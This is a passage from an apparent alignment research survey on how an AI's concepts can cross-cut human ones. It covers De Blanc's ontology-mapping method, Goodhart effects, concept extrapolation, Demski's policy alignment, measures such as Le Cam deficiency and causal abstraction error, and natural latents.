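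The argument is weakest where people value something for its own sake before they can detect it. Suppose the tiny machines could suffer. Their suffering might not affect anything people currently have a category for, yet people would probably care about it if they understood. Christiano would reply that they will find out later if their deliberation goes well. They could then stop building the machines, but the earlier suffering would still be a loss, and no question in today's human terms could have revealed it.

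## Can human values be translated into a cross-cutting model?

An AI that merges species 2 with species 3 can't pursue "gather food" exactly, but it could approximate it. It might score each of its own categories by how well that category matches "food", then aim for a high score. De Blanc proposed a way to calculate such scores, using the example of an agent that had to keep a region of space at a certain temperature.

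### Two maps between two models

His method covers models with a finite list of hidden states, which the agent never sees directly. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading whose probabilities depend only on that state. People wrote the agent's goal in terms of an old model, but the agent has a new one that it considers more accurate. Both models have the same possible actions and sensor readings.

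The method looks for two random maps. One, φ, turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities for the states of the old one. The other, which we can call ψ, goes from the old model to the new. De Blanc wants each model to simulate the other through these maps, so he makes four comparisons:

- what the new model predicts after an action, against what we get by translating the state into the old model, predicting there and translating back
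- what the old model predicts after an action, against what we get by going through the new model in the same way
- the sensor readings that the new model expects in a state, against those that the old model expects in the translated state
- the sensor readings that the old model expects in a state, against those that the new model expects in the translated state.

He measures every mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and adds them all up. A computer then adjusts both maps to make the total as small as possible. (The formula printed in the paper also translates the sensor readings themselves. This must be a slip, because a reading isn't a state of either model.)

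The map φ then gives every state of the new model a value:

value of new state t = sum over old states s of [ φ(s | t) × value of s ]

The agent plans with the new model and uses φ only to score the outcomes.

De Blanc expects good maps between two models of the same reality to exist because both models should resemble that reality, and therefore each other. This argument is weak when the models cross-cut, because each can be accurate about what it covers while leaving out different things. For example, one model might track only the sum of LDL and HDL, and the other only their difference.

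A map based on structure alone can also find the wrong counterpart. The six-plant table has the same pattern when we read it from bottom to top, so the pattern gives no reason to translate {1} as "food" rather than "ornament". A sensor reading that shows whether the plant nourished someone would tell us which translation is right. De Blanc's method uses sensor readings, but it doesn't cover agents whose sensors or actions change, or models with continuous states. He calls it ad hoc and says the computation isn't feasible for large models.

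### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps until no step helped. Its runs ended at several different maps, and de Blanc reports the best result of ten runs. The last column of the table applies the same map to a different goal, which is to stand in the third of the four old places.

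| New place | Old place, according to φ | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the third old place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent keeps its original goal and goes to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc thinks this is the most natural answer, but allows that the agent might instead stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

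The other goal is harder to interpret. "The third place" could mean two steps from the left end, which is now the middle place, or next to the right end, which is now the fourth. The map gives the fourth place full value and the middle one about half. The old model doesn't determine which the designers meant, because both descriptions fit the same place in it.

The two models cross-cut if we think of the old one as dividing a corridor into four equal lengths and the new one as dividing it into five. The last fifth lies entirely inside the last quarter, so an agent can reach the original goal with certainty by going there. No fifth lies entirely inside the third quarter. Three-quarters of the fourth fifth does, so the table's value of 1 for that pair would be too high. The map gives 1 because the new fourth place behaves more like the old third place than like any other old place.

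When the middle place is translated into the other model and back, it comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time and as one of its neighbours almost all the rest, so De Blanc's observation that the round trip nearly recovers a state is too generous there. Simulation is poor there too. If we use the old model to predict a step left from the middle, it puts the agent at the left end with a probability of about 51 per cent and in the correct place with a probability of about 36 per cent. These errors occur even with the best maps that the program found.

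*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) starts from descriptions instead of an old model. The designers describe what they care about with text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers. The agent learns a model of its surroundings during a training period, then looks for structures in the model that match the descriptions, and only then starts to pursue its goal. Hibbard wanted to prevent agents from fooling their own sensors. An agent gains nothing by doing this if it values the state of the world according to its model.

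Hibbard accepts that the descriptions may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. In the plant example, a strict match to a description of food would find only {1} and miss species 2, while a loose match would also find {2, 3} and so include species 3. If a strict match finds nothing, we at least know there is a problem. A method that always returns the closest available map will give {2, 3} a score whether or not that score means much.

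### Optimizing an averaged value

Suppose food is worth 1 and every other plant is worth 0. If species 2 and 3 are equally common, averaging gives {2, 3} a value of 0.5. Now suppose an AI has to buy one plant, that a plant from {1} costs 0.6, and that a plant from {2, 3} costs 0.05. The AI compares:

- {1}: 1 − 0.6 = 0.40
- {2, 3}: 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45

The AI buys from {2, 3}. If the cheap supply is all species 3, the buyer pays 0.05 for a medicine and the true result is −0.05, whereas a plant of species 1 would have brought 0.40.

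The average is correct for a plant drawn at random from {2, 3}, but an AI that looks for low prices doesn't draw at random. If many people want food and few want medicine, buyers will bid up the price of species 2, and the cheap plants in the group will mostly be species 3. The AI's choice is right only if species 2 makes up more than 45 per cent of the cheap supply.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control something. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Extrapolation* that selecting for a substitute measure also selects for the difference between the substitute and the real goal. The more options an AI can search through, the more likely it is to find one where the difference is large.

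Averaging also fails when a goal depends on several plants at once. Suppose the goal is at least one food plant in a basket of ten, all from {2, 3}. Applying the half-and-half translation to each plant separately gives a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of success. But if one farmer grew all ten, they are probably the same species, and the chance is about one half. The map describes single plants and doesn't record how one plant's species depends on another's.

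### What the remedies cost

The table shows the results of several ways to avoid this mistake in the buying example, when the cheap supply is either all species 2 or all species 3. In the last row, asking someone to inspect a plant costs 0.1.

| What the AI does | Cheap supply is species 2 | Cheap supply is species 3 | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the averaged value | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
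| Plans with a model that separates the species | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 |
| Buys only what is certainly food | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Asks a person to inspect the cheap plants | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.575 |

**Planning in the common refinement** keeps everything that people value and everything the AI can predict. But a realistic refinement takes a lot of work to build, and the AI must be able to tell the finer cells apart when it chooses. For example, a stored list of species won't help an AI in a market if its sensors can't tell species 2 from species 3.

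**Adding human variables to the AI's model** takes less learning, because the AI needs only the variables that matter for its goal. Adding a yes/no variable for food splits the AI's cells into {1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5} and {6}. The AI can then gather food exactly without learning to separate 4 from 5. But if people later ask for medicine, the same problem will arise in {4, 5}.

The AI also has to use the new variable in its predictions. Developers could train a separate program to recognize food from the AI's sensor data, and it would work on plants that the AI can examine, but it wouldn't help the AI decide what to plant for next year. If the AI predicts next year's harvest only in chemical groups, it will still predict "{2, 3}", which still translates to 0.5.

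A variable is useful even when the AI can't currently observe it. An AI with a food variable can represent that the cheap plants may or may not be food, and can work out that testing one is worthwhile. In the example, a test would raise the average result from 0.45 to 0.675, so it is worth up to 0.225. An AI without the variable is in the same state, "{2, 3}", before and after the test, so it has no reason to test.

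**Acting only where every translation agrees** avoids the bad outcome without any new information. The AI treats {2, 3} as if it might all be species 3 and buys species 1. On average, this is slightly worse than buying the cheap supply if that supply is random (0.40 instead of 0.45), and much worse if it is species 2. If plants from {1} cost more than 1, the AI buys nothing.

A cautious AI that gathers only what is certainly food can still gather some, because one of its cells lies entirely inside the food category. No cell lies entirely inside the medicine category, so with the same caution it would never gather any medicine. That could be disastrous for someone with a fever, since doing nothing is safe only if people can manage without the AI's help.

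**Asking people** takes their time, and somebody has to recognize which questions are worth asking. It also works only if the AI's model can represent the answer. Suppose a person says that one plant from {2, 3} is food and another isn't. An AI that can't tell the two plants apart will receive contradictory answers about what it treats as the same thing.

The contradiction probably means that the AI's category merges something the person separates. One question can't reveal this, and even several can miss it. If the two species are equally common and the AI chooses plants at random, five questions all get the same answer one time in sixteen, and ten questions do so one time in 512. Developers could use such conflicts to find the cells that need splitting, though they would first have to rule out careless answers and disagreement between people.

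### Extending a concept to new cases

Sometimes the world changes so that an old concept no longer gives a clear answer, even though neither the person nor the AI has made a mistake. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, calls this model splintering. Franklin and colleagues give the example of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, because a person whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive and their brain began to decay. An AI police officer with the old definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons for murder.

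Defining death as a stopped heart and defining it as a dead brain used to give coinciding categories. Heart surgery and ventilators made those categories cross-cutting, though neither definition changed. A heart transplant patient's heart stops while the brain survives, and a ventilator can keep a heart beating after the brain has died. An AI that learned "death" from nineteenth-century records could have learned either definition, and nobody could have told which from how it classified the cases in those records.

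Franklin and colleagues use "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They point out that legislatures spend much of their time on this. The result can be a new category. For example, most American states now count somebody as dead if either their circulation and breathing or their whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. If doctors learn to repair brains, Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again.

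In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this on a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same rewards. In the test, the coin could be anywhere.

An ordinary agent trained for 200 million time steps got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, little better than the 55.50 per cent for a program that moved right at random. The agent had learned to go right, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

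The researchers then let another agent explore 50 of the new levels without any rewards. Their algorithm used what the agent saw to produce two candidate goals, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right end and getting the coin. The researchers then tried two ways of using them:

- An agent that maximized the average of the two candidates got the coin 65.42 per cent of the time.
- When a person could look at one picture typical of each candidate and choose between them, the resulting agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. It also turned back for coins that it had passed.

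Averaging was fairly safe here because an agent can often get the coin and then go right, which satisfies both candidates. But a single plant can't be both species 2 and species 3, so the AI can't satisfy both candidates by averaging the plant's value.

The result shows how much one answer from a person can achieve when an AI has already narrowed the possibilities to two. The two candidates differed in something visible on the screen, so the agent had the information it needed to act on the answer. The experiment therefore tests an AI that hasn't settled which of its distinctions people care about, not one that lacks the distinction. It covers only one game, and because the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers can't easily check whether it would find the right candidates elsewhere.

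### Human concepts or better ones?

These remedies mostly assume that the AI should adapt to human concepts. But human concepts can be crude or mistaken, and an AI that predicts better than people do may have good reason to use different ones. Researchers disagree about how much the human model should constrain the AI.

One argument for human concepts is that people use them to define what they value. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that what people want depends on latent variables, which they infer but don't observe. For example, people want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. Such a goal is defined in terms of the person's model of the world, so an AI can't remove the human concept from it without deciding what should replace it.

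*Policy Alignment* (Demski, 2018) argues that a helpful AI should use people's beliefs as well as their values. An AI could know exactly what people value and still do something they strongly oppose, because it judges the consequences differently. If a plan looks excellent to the AI and terrible to people, and there is no time to test who is right, an AI that combines human values with its own beliefs would carry out the plan. Demski argues that it should instead choose the action that people would expect to be best.

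The buying example illustrates his point. People who know the market may believe that only one cheap plant in ten is food. They then value the cheap plant at 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 and would rather pay for species 1. An AI that uses its own average of 0.5 buys the cheap one. The people's belief about prices protects them even though they know nothing about chemical groups.

Demski also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate values from beliefs. Mathematically, we can raise the probability an agent assigns to an event and reduce how much it cares about what happens in that event, without changing any of its choices. For example, a shopper who always ignores cheap plants might think they are unlikely to be food, or might not care much whether cheap food is available. An AI that tried to keep the shopper's values and replace their beliefs would have to guess which explanation is right. Asking people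 about their reasons can help, but their answers are also behaviour that the AI has to interpret.

The obvious objection to tying an AI to the human model is that human beliefs are often bad. The AI would also give up the gain from extracting the useful compound in species 2 and 3. By Blackwell's theorem, whenever the human model doesn't refine the AI's, there is at least one decision in which relying on the human model causes a loss like this.

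Demski replies that people can learn, and that they can approve of a method without following every step. Someone who has seen a chemical test succeed many times can want the AI to extract whatever the test indicates. The AI may then use its own categories because the person believes they work. A critic of his proposal suggested that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its owner would object. Demski answered that this depends on whether the owner has reason to trust the AI's beliefs about lotteries. If not, the owner cannot tell an AI that knows the numbers from one that is overconfident.

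This reply seems right for decisions that people can check, such as extraction, where they soon find out whether they have the compound. It is weaker for decisions whose results come late or only once. It also matters less if the AI has time to explain itself, because both sides of the lottery argument would prefer an AI that convinced its owner before acting.

Human beliefs are partly incoherent, so the proposal requires the AI to decide which of them are errors. The AI also needs its own beliefs to estimate what people would expect, and it may estimate wrongly. Demski thinks the danger is smaller, because an AI that knows people would object to a plan won't carry it out. A plan may also be too complicated for anyone to understand, and Demski concedes that he has no entirely satisfactory answer.

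Franklin and colleagues take a middle position, writing that an AI should reason about concepts in a way people would find appropriate. Such an AI could revise its concept of death as medicine changes, but only in ways people would accept as faithful to what they cared about. This leaves room for better concepts than the ones people started with, but it also requires that someone be able to describe a proposed revision in terms people understand.

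As a compromise, the AI could predict with its own concepts and evaluate the results with human ones. This works well if the AI's model refines the human one, but if the models cross-cut, a prediction of {2, 3} still has no single human description to evaluate. People can decide how the AI should handle such cases, for example by averaging over the possible descriptions, avoiding the case or stopping to ask, and they could reasonably choose differently for a cheap snack than for a drug.

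## How can the distance from refinement be measured?

An AI that merges one rare pair of plants and an AI that merges half of all plants both fail the refinement test. The test is yes-or-no, so it doesn't show which failure is worse. Researchers have several ways to measure how large the failure is, but these often rank the same models differently.

### Conditional entropy

The conditional entropy of the human category, given the AI's, is the average uncertainty about the human category that remains once we know the AI's:

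H(human | AI) = − sum over pairs (h, a) of [ P(h, a) × log₂ P(h | a) ]

In the six-plant example, the AI's chemical groups {1} and {6} leave no uncertainty about a plant's human category. A plant in {2, 3} is equally likely to be food or medicine, which is one bit of uncertainty, and {4, 5} also leaves one bit. Two-thirds of the plants are in these two mixed groups, so the average uncertainty, H(human | AI), is 0.667 bits. In the other direction, each human category is split evenly between two chemical groups, so H(AI | human) is 1 bit.

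If every state has some chance of occurring, H(human | AI) is zero exactly when the AI's model refines the human's. The two models therefore cross-cut exactly when H(human | AI) and H(AI | human) are both above zero. For the better-informed AI with cells {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}, H(human | AI) is zero and H(AI | human) is 0.667 bits.

### Variation of information

The variation of information is the sum of the two conditional entropies, and it is 1.667 bits for the human and AI categories. Marina Meilă introduced it in 2003 for comparing ways of sorting the same items, according to *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021). It is zero only when the two classifications are the same. *Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015) gives its maximum as the logarithm of the number of items, or log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits for the six species.

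Variation of information is a true distance, so going from one classification to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. But it adds the losses in both directions, so the total doesn't show which direction the loss is in. An AI that merely knew more than people would score above zero, even though its model would be missing nothing people care about.

It also produces a strange ranking. A model that puts all six plants in one category is 1.585 bits from the human categories, which is closer than the AI's model. Measures that compare pairs of items rank these two models the other way. The AI's model groups 5 of the 15 possible pairs of plants differently from people, while the one-category model groups 12 differently.

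Dividing by the maximum to get a score between 0 and 1 also makes the score depend on the size of the set. The AI's score would be 1.667/2.585, or about 0.64. If botanists split every species into two subspecies that neither model distinguishes, the maximum rises to 3.585 bits and the score falls to 0.46, even though the disagreement between the two models is unchanged. For this reason, *A Split-Merge Framework for Comparing Clusterings* (2012) warns against using this score to compare sets of different sizes.

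### Le Cam's deficiency

Blackwell's theorem leaves many pairs of information sources unranked, because each is better for some decision. Lucien Le Cam's deficiency measures how much we could lose by using one in place of the other. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) gives the example of a physicist who could estimate the half-life of carbon-14 either by counting the decays in two hours or by timing how long a million decays take.

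To find the deficiency of the AI's model with respect to the human one, we look for the translation map that best imitates the human categories, and record its error for the species where it does worst:

δ(AI, human) = min over maps K of [ max over species s of TV( K(AI's cell for s), human category of s ) ]

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1. (Some authors use a scale from 0 to 2, as *Some thoughts on Le Cam's statistical decision theory* (2011) does, and their deficiencies are twice as large.)

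For {2, 3}, a map that always outputs "food" is right about species 2 and completely wrong about species 3. The best map outputs each label half the time, which gives an error of 0.5 for both species, so the deficiency is 0.5. It is also 0.5 in the other direction, where the best map from "food" outputs {1} half the time and {2, 3} half the time. A deficiency of zero means that some map reproduces the other model perfectly, which for partitions means refinement.

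The table compares four models with the human categories.

| Model | H(human \| model) | H(model \| human) | Variation of information | δ(model, human) | δ(human, model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's four groups | 0.667 | 1 | 1.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The better-informed AI | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A list of all six species | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One category for everything | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0 |

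Le Cam's distance is the larger of the two deficiencies, and it is 0.5 for each of the first three models. Only δ(model, human) is relevant to whether an AI can represent human categories.

### What a deficiency of 0.5 means for decisions

Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, proves that the deficiency equals the largest average loss that the poorer source can cause, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 and all frequencies of the states. For example, suppose only species 2 and 3 grow in a valley, in equal numbers, and we earn 1 for correctly saying whether a plant is food. We earn 1 on average using the human categories and 0.5 using the AI's.

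If we fix the frequencies, we get a smaller number. With six equally common species, the largest possible loss is 1/3, because the AI's best guess at the human category is wrong for two of the six species. The loss in real decisions is usually smaller. In deciding which plants to eat, the AI lost 1/6 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 1/12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang also considers people who have several sources and can choose one after learning what the decision is, but can't combine them. If they have both the human categories and the AI's, and want to match someone who can recognize every species, either classification alone has a deficiency of 0.5. By Wang's formula, being able to choose between the two reduces this to 0.4. The worst case is having to name the species when species 1 and 6 each appear 10 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each. With either classification,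 the best guess is then right 60 per cent of the time, whereas combining the two would always identify the species.

A related result limits what developers can achieve by making an AI describe things in the same code as people. According to *Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (2025), the mismatch between the two codes plus the error in recovering the original categories must be at least as large as the deficiency between the original models. For the plants, this sum must be at least 0.5. If the codes match perfectly, the recovery error alone is 0.667, because the only code both sides can always agree on is "plant", and the human category has to be guessed from that.

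Deficiencies are easy to calculate for small partitions, but Mariucci notes that explicit calculations are rare in general. *Le Cam Distortion* (2025) applies the idea to moving a trained system from one setting to another. It searches only a limited family of maps and replaces total variation with a quantity that is easier to estimate. Its guarantees hold only if the best map belongs to that family and the estimate is accurate.

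### The same data, different effects

The measures so far compare how models sort states, so they miss differences in what the models predict about actions. Suppose half the leaves of a plant are red and half are green, and that 90 per cent of red leaves and 10 per cent of green ones contain a toxin. In one model, the red pigment triggers the toxin. In the other, the toxin turns the leaf red. Both models use the same two variables and predict the same data, so the variation of information and the deficiency between them are both zero. But if someone picks a leaf without looking at its colour and turns it red by adding the pigment, the first model predicts a 90 per cent chance of toxin and the second predicts 50 per cent.

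Some older measures compare causal models by counting the arrows that differ, or the pairs of variables for which the two models predict different effects. Beckers and colleagues object that such counts don't show how far apart the predictions are. The counts here are 1 and 2. They would be the same if 51 per cent of red leaves and 49 per cent of green leaves were toxic, even though the choice of model would then hardly matter.

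### Approximate abstraction

Beckers and colleagues instead measure the distance between predicted outcomes. Their measure compares a coarse model with a finer one, so we need a finer model of the same system, such as the list of species, to judge a person's model and an AI's.

As in the voting example, we get one prediction by translating the fine model's outcome and another by running the translated intervention in the coarse model. The error is the largest distance between the two, over all interventions and background conditions:

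error = min over translations of conditions [ max over interventions and conditions of distance( translated fine outcome, coarse outcome ) ]

Taking the minimum means that we match up the background conditions in whichever way gives the coarse model the lowest error. The error is zero exactly when the coarse model is a causal abstraction of the fine one.

Suppose, as before, that species 1 and 2 nourish, 3 and 4 bring down a fever, and 5 and 6 do nothing. We can set the distance to 0 if the predicted outcome is right and 1 if it is wrong. The human categories have an error of 0. A model based on the AI's groups has to predict one outcome for {2, 3}, which will be wrong for one of the two species, so its error is 1. If we predict the colour of an extract instead, the AI's groups have an error of 0 and the human categories an error of 1.

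The worst case can be misleading if it would almost never happen. Beckers and colleagues give the example of heating a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. They also define a version that averages the error over the ways people are likely to carry out each coarse intervention. If someone told to give a plant from {2, 3} picks each species half the time, the error falls to 0.5. Another version gives the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size, for researchers who care only about serious mistakes.

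The distance is also a choice. Beckers and colleagues give the example of two researchers with the same data, one who wants to predict gender and one who wants to predict height. Each can give the other's variable a weight of zero. Similarly, someone who wants food could put all the weight on whether the patient was nourished.

### Abstraction error

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object that this forces researchers to decide how important the coarse variables are when they have only just invented them. They instead compare the probabilities of outcomes, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a fair coin decides which of two models produces an outcome, the distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives on average about the coin flip. It is 0 if the models give every outcome the same probability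 and 1 if a single outcome always reveals which model produced it.

Their abstraction error is the largest such distance over all interventions on the coarse variables, including doing nothing:

error = max over coarse interventions i of JS( coarse prediction for i, translated fine prediction for i )

To get the fine model's prediction, we have to state how likely each way of carrying out the coarse intervention is. For the two models of red leaves, the error is 0.38. It would be under 0.01 if leaf colour changed the chance of toxin by only 2 percentage points.

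Suppose now that the AI's model gives each plant in {2, 3} a 50 per cent chance of nourishing the patient and a 50 per cent chance of bringing down a fever, and does the same for {4, 5}. If a clinic picks evenly within each group, the model predicts its overall results correctly and the abstraction error is 0. The averaged error of Beckers and colleagues is still 0.5, because the model is wrong about individual plants. For example, a patient who gets species 2 is always nourished, but the model gives that outcome only a 50 per cent chance.

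If the clinic's supplier then stocks only species 3, every patient who gets a plant from {2, 3} loses the fever and none is nourished. The abstraction error rises to 0.56, although the model still fits the old records perfectly. Rischel and Weichwald make the same point about diets that change total cholesterol. Using Spirtes and Scheines's figures, we would predict from a survey that people whose total is 3 have a 61 per cent risk of heart disease. The abstraction error is 0.18 if doctors reach that total with the drug that gives an 80 per cent risk, and 0.47 if they use the one that gives a 10 per cent risk.

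Rischel and Weichwald chose the Jensen–Shannon distance because the error of several successive translations is at most the sum of their separate errors. They show that with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the total can exceed that sum. In their example, they simplify a model of two air conditioners and a room's temperature by removing the effect of one air conditioner, then the effect of the other. When both are set to maximum, the two steps have divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the overall divergence is 1.52. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37, which is below their sum. This limit on the total error matters if people translate an AI's model into an intermediate one before translating it into their own.

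### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Recent measures mostly extend these two. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors across environments as well as interventions, which would help if the frequency of species 2 and 3 varied from place to place. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) measures how well results from one system carry over to another, and researchers can limit the measure to the interventions and outcomes that interest them.

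In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten systems, including a gas, a gene network and a computer processor. Each system had a correct coarse explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. Observational and information-theoretic measures didn't reliably distinguish the broken explanations from the correct ones. In six further tests, most of the faults left the observed data unchanged or appeared only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for explanations of neural networks, detected two of the six.

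Only their own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six faults. It averages the gap between coarse and fine predictions over randomly chosen interventions, and it also disturbs the variables that the explanation leaves out. If those variables are irrelevant, disturbing them should change nothing. Versions without this step missed two of the six faults. In the plant example, this step would mean swapping species 2 for species 3 within the same chemical group and checking whether the patient's outcome changes.

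For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation. But the researchers supplied the correct translation for every system, so the test doesn't show that the measure would reject a contorted translation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the measure alone wouldn't.

### One case in a thousand

Suppose one in 1,000 plants that look like food is a poisonous lookalike, and an AI merges it with the safe ones. The conditional entropy is only about 0.011 bits, even though the distinction between poisonous and safe plants might be the most important one in the model.

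We can compare this with a second AI that separates the poisonous plant but merges sweet and sour apples, which are equally common. Suppose serving each kind of apple the best way is worth 1 and serving it the wrong way is worth 0.98. A safe meal is worth 1, a poisonous one is worth −500, and skipping a meal is worth 0. The decision loss is how much lower the average value of our choices is with the merged category than with the separate ones.

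| Measure | Merges sweet and sour apples | Merges safe and poisonous plants |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional entropy | 1 bit | 0.011 bits |
| Deficiency | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest loss at these frequencies, payoffs from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Decision loss | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Conditional entropy is nearly 90 times higher for merging the apples than for merging the poisonous plant, but decision loss is 50 times higher for merging the poisonous plant. Deficiency is the same for both because it doesn't depend on how common the plants are or on what is at stake. The loss in any decision is at most the deficiency multiplied by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. For the poisonous plant, this limit is about 250, which is 500 times the actual loss.

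Like conditional entropy, an average causal measure can hide rare errors. Méloux and colleagues accept scores up to 0.10 for a correct explanation, so one that was completely wrong about one intervention in 1,000 would pass with a score of around 0.001. Enough testing could still distinguish this score from zero, but they found that the number of interventions required grows in proportion to the rarity of the error. To have a 95 per cent chance of coming across the poisonous plant, we would need to test about 3,000 random plants. With 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and the estimated conditional entropy would then be exactly zero. Testers who know which cases are dangerous can look for them directly, which takes far fewer tests.

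*Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) handles rarity differently. For one of its two scores, it sets the root causes of the rare event by hand and measures how reliably the event follows in the simplified model. The many cases in which nothing happens therefore don't dilute the score.

### What we need to know to weigh a distinction

Calculating a decision loss requires much more knowledge than the other measures. We need to know how often each state occurs, which options are available, the payoff of each option in each state, and how both models sort the states. The same pair of models can also give opposite results for different decisions. Using the AI's plant categories instead of the human ones lowers the expected payoff by 1/6 when we choose what to eat, but raises it by 1/3 when we extract the useful compound.

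Rough figures are often enough. In the table, merging the poisonous plant is the worse mistake whenever the harm of poisoning is more than ten times the value of a meal, so the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure of 500. Frequencies matter just as much. If the lookalike made up one plant in a million, its loss would be 0.0005 and merging the apples would be the worse mistake.

The harder problem is that someone has to know the distinction exists. If nobody has discovered that the lookalike is poisonous, people will give both plants the same payoff and calculate a loss of zero. Deficiency partly avoids this problem because it covers every possible payoff, but it still requires a list of states that separates the two plants.

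Rischel and Weichwald draw a sensible line here. If we know what task a model is for, we can judge it by the actions it recommends, and it doesn't have to resemble any other model. A general measure of resemblance is for when we don't yet know the task. The choice also depends on what information we have:

| What we want to know | Measure | What we need |
|---|---|---|
| Can the AI's model express every human category? | Deficiency of the AI's model with respect to the human one (zero means yes) | Which categories overlap |
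| How uncertain are we about the human category, on average, if we know the AI's? | Conditional entropy | How common each overlap is |
| How different are the two classifications overall? | Variation of information | How common each overlap is |
| How much could we lose in a decision nobody has thought of yet? | Deficiency, multiplied by the range of payoffs | Which categories overlap, and the best and worst payoffs |
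| Does a coarse model predict the overall results of our actions? | Abstraction error | A finer model or experiments, and how people will carry out each action |
| Does it predict each individual case? | Approximate abstraction | The same, plus a distance between outcomes |
| How much does a merged distinction cost in this decision? | Decision loss | Frequencies, options and payoffs |

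## Do AI systems' concepts cross-cut human ones?

The plant examples assume that the AI's categories cross-cut the human ones. Real AI systems learn about the same world as people, often from human writing, which might push them towards the same concepts, or at least towards concepts that can be translated into human ones.

### A guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions one agent's concept must be a function of another agent's concepts, however strange the other agent is. Their theorem concerns two agents who observe the same two things, such as two leaves from one plant. Each agent explains the leaves with a latent variable, one that it infers but doesn't observe. The theorem has three assumptions:

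- Both agents give the same probabilities to everything they might observe about the two leaves.
- They agree on how to divide the data, in this case into the first leaf and the second.
- Each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the leaves. Once we know its value, one leaf tells us nothing more about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

Under these assumptions, the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's variable if and only if each leaf alone determines the first agent's variable. This property is called redundancy, and a variable with both properties is called a natural latent.

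Suppose that every leaf reveals its species and that leaves from one species otherwise vary independently. The botanist's variable, species, then has both properties. An AI's variable could not merge species 2 with species 3. If it did, the third assumption would require the AI to treat two leaves from a plant in the merged group as independent. If the two species were equally common, the AI would then expect half the pairs from that group to contain one leaf of each species. No plant produces such a pair, so the AI's predictions would differ from the botanist's, which the first assumption rules out.

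Redundancy is necessary because the other agent could use a complete description of the first leaf as its latent variable. Given that description, the second leaf can't add any information about the first. The botanist's variable is a function of the description only if the first leaf determines it. By the same argument, the second leaf must determine it too.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable with the mediation property determines every variable that each part reveals on its own. So each part has to reveal the human concept, but the concept doesn't have to account for the whole connection between the parts. Each leaf shows whether the plant is food, for example, even though "food" doesn't explain why two leaves from species 1 have more in common than a leaf from species 1 and a leaf from species 2. An AI that met the assumptions could therefore express the goal of gathering food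 exactly.

Their main physical example is temperature. When a gas has settled in a sealed container, any chunk with a huge number of molecules gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth explains why this should hold for any observer, even a superintelligent alien. Collisions amplify the slightest uncertainty about the molecules until only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict what the gas will do. De Blanc's agent, which had to keep a region at a certain temperature, should therefore find temperature again after it changes its model of physics.

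### Where the guarantee runs out

Few variables meet the conditions for a natural latent exactly. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects the redundancy condition with Gács and Körner's common information and the mediation condition with Wyner's. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal, and according to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), one per cent of noise is enough to make them differ.

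Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for error. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

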